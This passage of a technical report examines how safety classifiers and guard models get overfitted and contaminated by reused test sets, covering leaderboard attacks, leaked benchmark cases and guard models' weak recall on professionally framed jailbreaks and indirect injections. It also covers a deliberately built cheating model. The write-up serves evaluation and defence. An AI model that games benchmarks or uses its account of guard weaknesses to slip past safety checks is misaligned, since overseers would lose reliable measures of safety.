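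Hardt later found a way to keep the Ladder publishing scores. The attacker must already know some of the labels, perhaps because those cases are easy. Suppose they know 300 of the 1,000. They start by getting most of the 300 wrong on purpose and submit coin-toss labels for the rest. With each submission, they correct enough of the 300 to beat the previous best by the margin. The Ladder then publishes a score, and subtracting the known labels' contribution shows how well the coin-toss labels did.

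He proved that if a leaderboard publishes scores close to the real ones, its worst-case error can't shrink faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. His fix, the Shaky Ladder, therefore adds random noise to both the comparison with the previous best and the published score. Its error shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithms.

In simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise with a standard deviation about three times that of a random list's score removed most of the inflation. With 100 lists and 1,000 cases, it would cut the attacker's result from about 60% to 53%, but its standard deviation would be 4.7 points, enough to hide version 5's gain of 1.5. Noise is more practical for a suite with 100,000 cases, where its standard deviation would be about half a point.

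### Separate scores for each slice reveal more

Reporting results by slice weakens the Ladder's protection, because each run then produces many scores. The Ladder gives developers new information only when a version sets a record. If they report ten slices, a version with a mediocre total may still set a record for catching added spaces, or for its average over added spaces and threats.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users weight several criteria as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for a given accuracy grows only with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. It also grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$, the size needed to score every submission accurately. On the order of log *k* criteria are enough to reach that size.

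They tested the danger on stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Their attacker submitted thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to send every question to one of two language models, and then combined the promising routers by majority vote. One leaderboard published a total score only when it set a new record. The other published the scores on all tasks unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

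| Benchmark | False winners, record totals only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---:|---:|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

A false winner beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on questions the attacker had never used. Requiring a clear improvement helped, but the effect depended on how scores were reported. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with total scores and 66.8% with scores by task.

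These were deliberate attacks that used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than the forum would ever make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They also found that in theory the problem grows much more slowly if users compare models on one criterion at a time instead of on any weighted mixture of criteria.

### What researchers found in practice

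If ordinary development resembled these attacks, old benchmarks would be useless by now. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes). They built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and one of 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and following the original selection and labeling procedures as closely as they could.

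| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings barely changed and the later models' lead over earlier ones grew. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the later models had owed their lead to chance features of the old images, that lead should have shrunk, so the drop in scores doesn't look like overfitting.

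Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the originals. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, favoring those that more human labelers had matched to the class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set than on the original test, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. A safety team that sees a lower score on a fresh suite should therefore not assume that overfitting caused the drop.

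The study couldn't detect inflation that affects all models equally, since this would lower every score on the new test without changing the models' ranking. Recht and colleagues say detecting it would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, comes closer to this ideal because it divides each competition's test data into two parts. Contestants receive scores on one part, which determines the public ranking, while the other determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle hides the labels and limits how often people can submit, and contestants know that the final ranking will use other data.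 Developers who tune a classifier to their own suite may have none of these restraints.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for the good results. Pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had kept the same accuracies but made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%. Because the models' errors overlap so much, testing another similar model adds less opportunity to pick one that scores well by chance.

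The standard formula allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, to be scored on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with at most a 5% risk that any score is off by more than one point. Accounting for the models' similarity raises this number about fourfold. The models that an automated search produced for CIFAR-10 were even more similar, at about 97.5%, although the search used earlier results to choose what to try next. Mania and colleagues don't know whether the same is true outside image classification.

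Successive versions of a safety classifier probably share most of their errors too, but they lack another possible protection against overfitting, which is a large number of classes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) both cite research suggesting that having many classes reduces overfitting. A classifier that decides between "violates" and "allowed" has two classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

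### Seeing the failed cases

In all of these studies, people mostly used the test set to get scores. Score leakage is what developers learn about a test set from its scores. The forum's developers learn much more, because they open the list of failures and read each one. Case leakage happens when the test cases themselves, or details of how the classifier handled them, influence development.

An accuracy score on 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information, while a list of which cases failed can carry up to 1,000 bits. Someone with both the list and the classifier's decisions can work out the correct label for every case without guessing.

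Recht and colleagues suggest that ImageNet escaped overfitting partly because researchers used a fixed training set, which limited the kinds of models they could produce. A safety team, by contrast, adds to its training set in response to test failures. If version 6 misses "You are an id!ot", the developers add similar comments, and version 7 passes. The score rises even if the classifier is no better at other new spellings, much as DynaHate's M2 improved greatly on round 1 texts but not on round 3.

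*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much leaked test cases can inflate scores. Its "cheating model", deliberately built on the small language model BART, beat the best public leaderboard score in nine of ten tests. On a set of legal questions it scored 99.9%, against 75.7% for the best legitimate entry. Test cases can also get into a guard model's training data by accident.

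Tuning the threshold on the suite leaks much less. If the developers try 100 preset thresholds on one finished classifier, the guaranteed maximum error in the table above is 6.4 points, compared with 4.3 for a single threshold. The risk increases if they set a separate threshold for each slice, because each threshold then depends on fewer cases. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning other settings on test data as common practice too.

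Small slices inflate soonest. Imagine ten versions that each catch 80% of a certain kind of abuse in the long run, and whose errors are independent. If the developers pick the version with the best result on that slice, its score will on average be too high by:

| Harmful cases in the slice | Average inflation from picking the best of ten |
|---:|---:|
| 400 | 3 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 20 | 13 points |

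The effect is smaller if the versions resemble each other and larger if many cases share a seed. A developer who searches 30 small slices for signs of progress will probably find some even if nothing has improved.

Developers still have to read the failures in a regression suite, since they can't fix "id!ot" without seeing it.

### How often the forum can score its reserve

Estimates for new text have to come from the sealed reserve, and the amount of information that leaves it determines how long it lasts. Dwork and colleagues describe a counting argument that gives a rough budget. If the earlier answers could have come out in *A* different ways, they could have led the developers to at most *A* different classifiers. With 95% probability, the score of the classifier they actually build is then off by no more than

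$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

A pass or fail has two possible outcomes, so *m* of them give $A = 2^m$. An exact score on 500 texts has 501 possible values, so *m* scores give $A = 501^m$. For the forum's reserve of 500 texts, this works out as follows:

| Earlier scorings | Developers learn only pass or fail | Developers learn the exact score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
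| 1 | 6.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 8.0 points | 16.9 points |
| 10 | 10.3 points | 25.7 points |

If developers score a classifier twice a year and see only pass or fail, the guarantee stays within about 8 points for two years. If they see exact scores, the limit exceeds 8 points after a single run. If they see which of the 500 texts failed, the limit after one run is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful.

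These are worst-case limits, and the Kaggle results suggest that actual inflation from scores alone is usually much smaller. The limits are still useful for deciding what to restrict first. Hiding individual failures matters most, then replacing exact scores with a pass or fail, then reducing the number of runs. The person who holds the reserve can keep the exact scores private and publish them when the reserve is retired.

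A larger reserve also helps. To keep the limit at 5 points after four earlier scorings, the forum would need about 1,300 texts with pass-or-fail answers, or about 7,900 with exact scores. Reporting results by slice raises the limit much more. Suppose the reserve has five slices of 100 texts and the developers receive a pass or fail for each slice. After four runs they have had 20 answers, and the limit for any one slice is about 30 points. The forum would do better to set a pass mark for the whole reserve and look for weak slices in the open suite.

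The forum can also measure its own overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that the cleanest test would have been to collect a larger dataset at the start, split it at random and hide one part for several years. The forum could split its next 2,000 cases into random halves, keeping all variants of a seed together, then open one half to the developers and seal the other. The halves would differ in difficulty only by chance. If a later version scored 96% on the open half and 90% on the sealed half, the gap would be 6 points, give or take about 2 if the cases are independent. The forum could then attribute most of the gap to its own use of the open half.

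## Guard models on public and on newly written prompts

The forum can compare the open and sealed halves of its cases because they differ only by chance. People who test someone else's guard model rarely have two such halves, so they usually compare its results on published benchmarks with its results on prompts they wrote themselves. If the guard does worse on the new prompts, the cause may be contamination, where its training data included the benchmark cases or close copies of them. But the new prompts may instead be harder, or a larger share of them may be harmful.

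### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts. The 1,300 prompts taken from public datasets include harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules) from two collections, and harmless conversations.

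Young wrote the other 145 prompts for the study. The largest categories are requests framed as research (47) and as business (28). Six categories have ten prompts each: social engineering, direct attempts to override instructions, complex scenarios, boundary cases, mental health crises and plainly dangerous requests. The remaining ten prompts are harmless.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize to new prompts.

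### Counting harmful prompts alone

The two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By the paper's category counts, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Its score would drop by more than 31 points even though it had learned nothing from the public prompts.

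Comparing recall on harmful prompts avoids this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published percentages narrow it down. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 204, and got 24.8% of the 145 new prompts right, which is 36. The unknown is how many of those 36 were harmless. If *k* of the ten new harmless prompts were among them, then

$$\text{recall on new prompts} = \frac{36-k}{135}, \qquad \text{recall on public prompts} = \frac{204-(36-k)}{800}.$$

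The smallest and largest possible values of *k* give the limits of the gap. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation starts from 767 harmful prompts caught and 49 new prompts classified correctly.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public harmful prompts caught if *k* = 0 | 168 of 800 (21.0%) | 718 of 800 (89.8%) |
| New harmful prompts caught if *k* = 0 | 36 of 135 (26.7%) | 49 of 135 (36.3%) |
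| Gap if *k* = 0 | −5.7 points | 53.5 points |
| Public harmful prompts caught if *k* = 10 | 178 of 800 (22.3%) | 728 of 800 (91.0%) |
| New harmful prompts caught if *k* = 10 | 26 of 135 (19.3%) | 39 of 135 (28.9%) |
| Gap if *k* = 10 | 3.0 points | 62.1 points |

Llama Guard's published gap of 26 points almost disappears when only harmful prompts are compared. It did badly on those in both sets, and its public score was higher because it correctly allowed nearly all of the harmless public prompts. Qwen3Guard's gap remains and is probably near the upper limit, because Qwen3Guard allowed 91% of harmless prompts overall and so probably allowed about nine of the ten new ones.

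The other models fall between these two:

| Guard model | Published gap | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | Gap in recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
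| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

The paper gives public and new scores for only nine of the ten models. Its table of sources also has an error. The rows add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, because the harmless column adds up to 610, not the printed 510. The category counts do add up to 1,445, and they are probably right, because every published percentage for eight of the nine models matches a whole number of correct answers out of those counts. WildGuard's percentages are slightly inconsistent with each other, so its row is approximate.

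The recalculation also weakens the case for choosing a guard by its gap. A guard that decided by coin toss would have no gap. The two models with the smallest published gaps, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, correctly classified only about 65% of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and correctly classified 88% of the harmless ones, so it looks like a better choice despite its larger gap.

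### Harder prompts and disputed labels

Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points. But the new prompts are also framed differently from the public ones. Young describes the JailbreakBench prompts as openly harmful requests and most of the new ones as requests placed in a plausible professional setting. Together, the models were wrong in 96.8% of their decisions on the business-framed prompts. A guard trained on neither set would probably still classify the open requests more accurately.

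The public prompts also vary a lot in difficulty. The models made errors on 9% to 28% of the harmful JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category, but on 55% and 57% of the prompts in the two jailbreak collections. Those collections were public, so publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy for most guards. Publication could still have helped Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts.

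Some of the new labels are debatable. The boundary cases, which the guards were supposed to flag, include an ordinary question about household safety. The social engineering category includes a customer's plea for a late refund. A shop's chatbot may have to refuse the refund, but a guard meant to detect dangerous content should not flag the request. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards may have been built for a different one.

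Young's parsing rules cover "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial", Qwen3Guard's third label. If the program that read the verdicts treated "controversial" as safe or as unreadable, Qwen3Guard's score would drop most on borderline prompts, and the new set has many of them.

Unreadable verdicts affected other results. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, let through 12.5%. The remaining 38% were presumably answers without a clear verdict, which counted as errors. In 11.1% of its responses, this guard answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. Its small gap is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognizes new kinds of harm.

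Young acknowledges that the prompts written for the study may favor styles expected to succeed. The paper's limitations section says that these results can't prove contamination, and that the gap could come from a different mix of prompts, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in ability. This reading is more defensible than the abstract's, which links the gap to contamination.

It is still reasonable to suspect that guard models train on public test data. The download page of a widely used detector, Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, lists one of the two jailbreak collections in Young's public set among its datasets. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, one of the developers confirmed to the user timesler that the training data included public datasets. Young didn't test this detector, and the listing doesn't show which part of the collection went into training.

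### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers who train the classifiers themselves don't have to guess what was in the training data. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which try to override a developer's instructions to a language model. The harmless ones include ordinary questions and office emails from Enron.

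The classifiers were probes, simple statistical models trained to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones using the internal numbers (activations) that a language model produces while processing each prompt.

Fomin tested the probes in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the pooled prompts are divided into five parts, and the probe is trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part has been used for testing. Each dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for this test because they use the same password task.

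The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Language model behind the probe | Cross-validation | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

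The scores dropped by about 8 to 17 points. Using the datasets' official test splits didn't help, because those prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The Llama probe classified 94.5% of one dataset's official test prompts correctly when it had trained on prompts from the same source, but 69.1% of a sample from that dataset when it hadn't. On another dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. Cross-validation did not show which datasets would have large drops.

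This matters for Young's result because a probe in cross-validation trains on other prompts from the same source, not on the test prompts. A classifier can thus do much better on familiar benchmarks without memorizing any test cases. (Fomin found some exact duplicates across datasets, but all were harmless texts.) DynaHate showed a similar effect when its team held out annotators, whose personal style had inflated the scores.

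One explanation is that the probes learned to recognize the datasets. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can label an Enron email correctly just by recognizing its source. A separate classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two labels more evenly.

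Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. If *w* is a feature's weight in the full classifier and $w^{(-i)}$ its weight after retraining without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

$$r = \min_i \frac{w^{(-i)}}{w}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe (28%) were shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7, so the exact figure means little.

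Low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is misleading. The password datasets were the only ones devoted to extraction attacks, so a feature that detects such attacks and loses its weight without those datasets may have been responding to a real attack that the model couldn't learn from the others. The test itself has the same problem, because leaving out a dataset can remove a kind of attack as well as a writing style.

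A further comparison helps separate the two. Fomin also left entire categories out of training, so a probe tested on jailbreaks had not trained on any jailbreak datasets.

| Category tested | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Training on a second dataset of the same kind helped a lot for harmful requests but made almost no difference for jailbreaks and indirect injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails). What the probe learned from one jailbreak dataset hardly carried over to another, which is consistent with it having learned mainly the features of particular datasets.

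Even so, Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Removing all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. One remedy removed the activation directions that best identified the datasets. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, but raised it by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

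The forum could use leave-one-dataset-out testing if its training data come from several sources. If it has comments from five public datasets and its own moderators, it would train six classifiers, each leaving out one source. The test assumes that the sources differ, since two datasets made by the same method would resemble each other. It also doesn't involve anyone trying to evade the classifier.

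### One detector's fall from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. Protect AI's detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorization and a complete failure to generalize to newer attacks.

However, the detector wasn't built for the second test. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector of prompt injections and says that it does not detect jailbreaks. The harmful JailbreakBench prompts are direct requests for harmful content and don't try to override any instructions. If someone asks a chatbot for an insulting note about a colleague, a content guard should flag the request, but an injection detector should allow it. Missing every harmful prompt in this set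 is therefore roughly what the detector should do.

Fomin's tests of the same detector support this reading. The detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests, 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of password extraction attempts, while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts. It was better at jailbreaks than its model card suggests. But it caught only 8% of indirect prompt injections, a serious weakness against the kind of attack it is meant to detect, and better evidence against it than the JailbreakBench score.

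The figure of 0.000 has a second problem. Neves and colleagues describe the scores in that table as the highest F1 found by trying different thresholds. JailbreakBench has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667.$$

A maximum over all thresholds can't be lower than this, so the 0.000 must come from one fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged almost nothing. With an AUC of 0.600, its scores still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones slightly more often than chance.

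GuardNet, the new system, scored 0.923 on the 50 prompts, with a threshold that suited them, and 0.714 on JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench score is only 0.047 higher than a guard would get by flagging everything, and GuardNet wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts in that benchmark.

Other guards' detection rates vary just as much with the task. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 15.2% of password extraction attempts. PromptGuard 2, which Meta built to detect attacks on a model's instructions, caught 36.7% of the harmful requests and 100% of the extraction attempts. A developer could make either guard's detection rate appear to collapse by running the test it does well on first.

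### Why deleting exact copies isn't enough

Developers try to prevent contamination by searching their training data for test cases and deleting the matches. Many compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. The report on the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that samples n-grams at regular intervals through each training document and checks them against the benchmarks. The tool's first version failed on one benchmark because of a preprocessing mistake and mishandled another.

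Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, later searched Olmo 3's training data for test problems. They found that the data for one stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

Their main concern was semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. None of the published deletion methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

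Suites of altered texts are especially hard to protect by matching words. An 8-gram search can't match "You are an idiot", because the sentence has only four words. An exact search would find it but would miss "You are an id1ot". The forum could delete every exact test case from its training data and still leave in dozens of variants of the same seeds.

Comparing texts by meaning catches more duplicates. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that looks for exact and partial matches and a second that converts texts to embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that 15% to 40% of even the pairs with the most similar embeddings in their search weren't duplicates. Deleting similar texts would be particularly risky for contrast cases, because pairs such as "I hate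 immigrants" and "I love immigrants" are close in wording but have opposite labels.

Leftover duplicates can also raise scores on test cases that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues split the 250 problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half. They trained pairs of language models, each model on 10,000 examples. For one model in each pair, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworked versions of problems from the first half.

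| Language model | Gain on the half with duplicates | Gain on the other half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These gains are relative to the model trained without duplicates. Part of Olmo's gain on the other half comes from that model getting worse during training. The effect also varies by benchmark. In a separate experiment, reworked ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores. On MuSR, however, training on reworded versions of one half of the benchmark would have inflated scores on the other half, even if that other half had been kept private.

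In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a much narrower effect with exact copies. They trained small language models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to almost zero because the models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

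The two results may differ because Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without training on copies of them, while the models in the MuSR study had at least 7 billion and were already capable. If so, rewording a test can expose a model that has memorized exact text, but a good score on the reworded test doesn't rule out contamination. Both studies tested language models on problem solving, so the size of the effect in guard models remains unknown.

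### Separating memorization from difficulty

An outsider could learn more than Young's comparison shows by varying the age of the prompts and their framing separately. This takes four sets with the same harm types and the same proportion of harmless prompts: public direct requests, public requests with a professional framing, and new prompts of both kinds. The new ones have to date from after the guard's training. Two imaginary guards show how the results could differ:

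| Harmful prompts | Recall, guard A | Recall, guard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public, direct | 90% | 90% |
| Public, professional framing | 38% | 80% |
| New, direct | 88% | 45% |
| New, professional framing | 35% | 35% |

Testing only the first and last sets would show a 55-point drop for both guards. Guard A has trouble with professional framing in both public and new prompts. Guard B handles the framing well in public prompts but does badly on new prompts in general, so contamination is a plausible explanation. With 200 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 10 points.

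Guard B might have memorized particular prompts, or it might only have learned the style of the public datasets, as Fomin's probes did. Telling these apart requires control over the training. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) provides an example by comparing a language model trained on leaked test items with a clean counterpart trained on the same total number of examples.

A similar experiment for a guard would start with a pool of newly written prompts, checked by people who know the guard's policy. The researchers would divide the pool into random halves, keeping all variants of a seed together. They would then train three copies of the guard on the same ordinary data, replacing a few hundred examples with the first half of the pool for one copy and with the second half for another. The third copy would see neither half. All three would then take a test on both halves and on a separate set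 of prompts by other writers. Suppose the recall rates were:

| Copy of the guard | First half | Second half | Other writers' prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on neither half | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Trained on the first half | 85% | 72% | 35% |
| Trained on the second half | 72% | 85% | 35% |

The copy trained on the first half scores 50 points higher on that half than on the other writers' prompts. The two halves are equally hard, so 13 of those points (85 − 72) come from training on those particular prompts. Another 12 (72 − 60) come from training on prompts from the same source, since the copy was not trained on the second half but still scores higher on it than the clean copy does. The remaining 25 (60 − 35) reflect difficulty, because the clean copy, which was trained on neither half, also has this gap.

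The researchers should set each copy's threshold so that all copies have the same false positive rate on harmless prompts, including ones with a professional framing. Otherwise, a copy that had only become stricter would seem to have learned something. Because both halves use new prompts, the experiment also works with a finished guard such as Qwen3Guard, whatever its earlier training contained, and would show how much exposure can raise such a guard's score. Finding out whether the public prompts were in Qwen3Guard's original training data would require searching that data, including for reworded versions.

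## ANTHRO and NoisyHate: comparing test variants with what people write

Newly written prompts protect a test against contamination, but they may not resemble what abusers write. Evasion variants may have the same problem, whether a person or a program makes them. Researchers can check a suite's altered spellings by searching for them in large collections of real comments.

### How many generated spellings occur in real comments

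In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of producing altered spellings. Three are programs that apply fixed rules, as MTTM does. TextBugger makes typo-like changes such as swapping neighboring letters, VIPER replaces letters with accented ones, and DeepWordBug replaces them with look-alikes. The fourth, the team's own ANTHRO, collects spellings that people have written by searching 18.3 million texts for words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters.

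The team took a list of offensive words, generated every variant each method could produce, and counted how many of those variants appeared in real comments.

| Method | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | about 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of about 19,000 (0.13%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 51 of about 19,000 (0.27%) |
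| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | about 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |

The team measured the two columns differently. For Reddit, it used variants of only five common offensive words and counted a spelling if at least 50 different commenters had used it. For the news sites, it used variants of more than 3,000 words and counted any spelling that appeared at least once in 34 million comments. The Reddit collection was also over a hundred times larger. TextBugger's drop from 51.6% to 7.1% therefore doesn't show that news commenters disguise words less often.

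ANTHRO had a built-in advantage because every spelling it produces comes from a text that someone wrote. About 2 million of its source texts came from Reddit and 12.7 million from news comments, the same kinds of source the team then searched. The result is more informative about the rule-based programs. More than nine in ten of TextBugger's variants of the 3,000 words never appeared in 34 million comments.

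Searching for exact spellings can also make a program look more realistic than it is. One of TextBugger's variants of "dumb" is "dub", an ordinary word with a different meaning. The seed's label also no longer applies to such a variant. When Le and colleagues showed participants sentences altered by TextBugger and ANTHRO, the participants more often chose ANTHRO's version as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person.

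### Realism and coverage

The percentages in the table measure realism, the share of a suite's variants that people use. Coverage is the share of people's variants that the suite contains:

$$\text{realism} = \frac{\text{suite variants in use}}{\text{all suite variants}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{suite variants in use}}{\text{all variants in use}}.$$

Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose the forum's members have used 50 different spellings of "idiot" this year, and the developers have two suites:

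| Suite | Spellings in the suite | Of these, in use | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Picked by hand from old complaints | 10 | 9 | 90% | 18% |
| Generated by a program | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% | 90% |

The first suite would miss most weaknesses, since it lacks 41 of the 50 spellings. The second would find more, but its total score would be a poor measure of how well the classifier handles the spellings people use. If the classifier catches 40 of the 45 spellings in use and 480 of the other 955, it scores 52% on the whole suite but 89% on the spellings in use. The forum could keep the unused spellings, since someone may adopt them later, but it should score them separately.

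Both measures count each spelling once, however common it is. If the nine spellings in the first suite account for 700 of the 1,000 times that members disguised the word, the suite covers 18% of the distinct spellings but 70% of their uses.

Le and colleagues searched the same comments for all four methods, so their counts show the methods' relative coverage. The counts can't be used to calculate any method's absolute coverage, because that would require the total number of spellings people used. ANTHRO matched about 16,000 spellings in the news comments and TextBugger about 11,000, so ANTHRO's coverage was about one and a half times TextBugger's. ANTHRO's realism was nearly eight times as high, but the gap in coverage was smaller because TextBugger generated five times as many spellings.

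### How NoisyHate put real spellings into test cases

Ye, Le and Lee (2025), two of whom had also worked on ANTHRO, built the *NoisyHate* test set from spellings that people had written online. According to the card for the dataset, *Noisy_Hate_Data*, they started with about 2 million public comments from the Civil Comments platform. They removed duplicates, links, numbers and special characters, along with any sentence containing a non-standard English word. A program then replaced words in the remaining comments with human-written variants.

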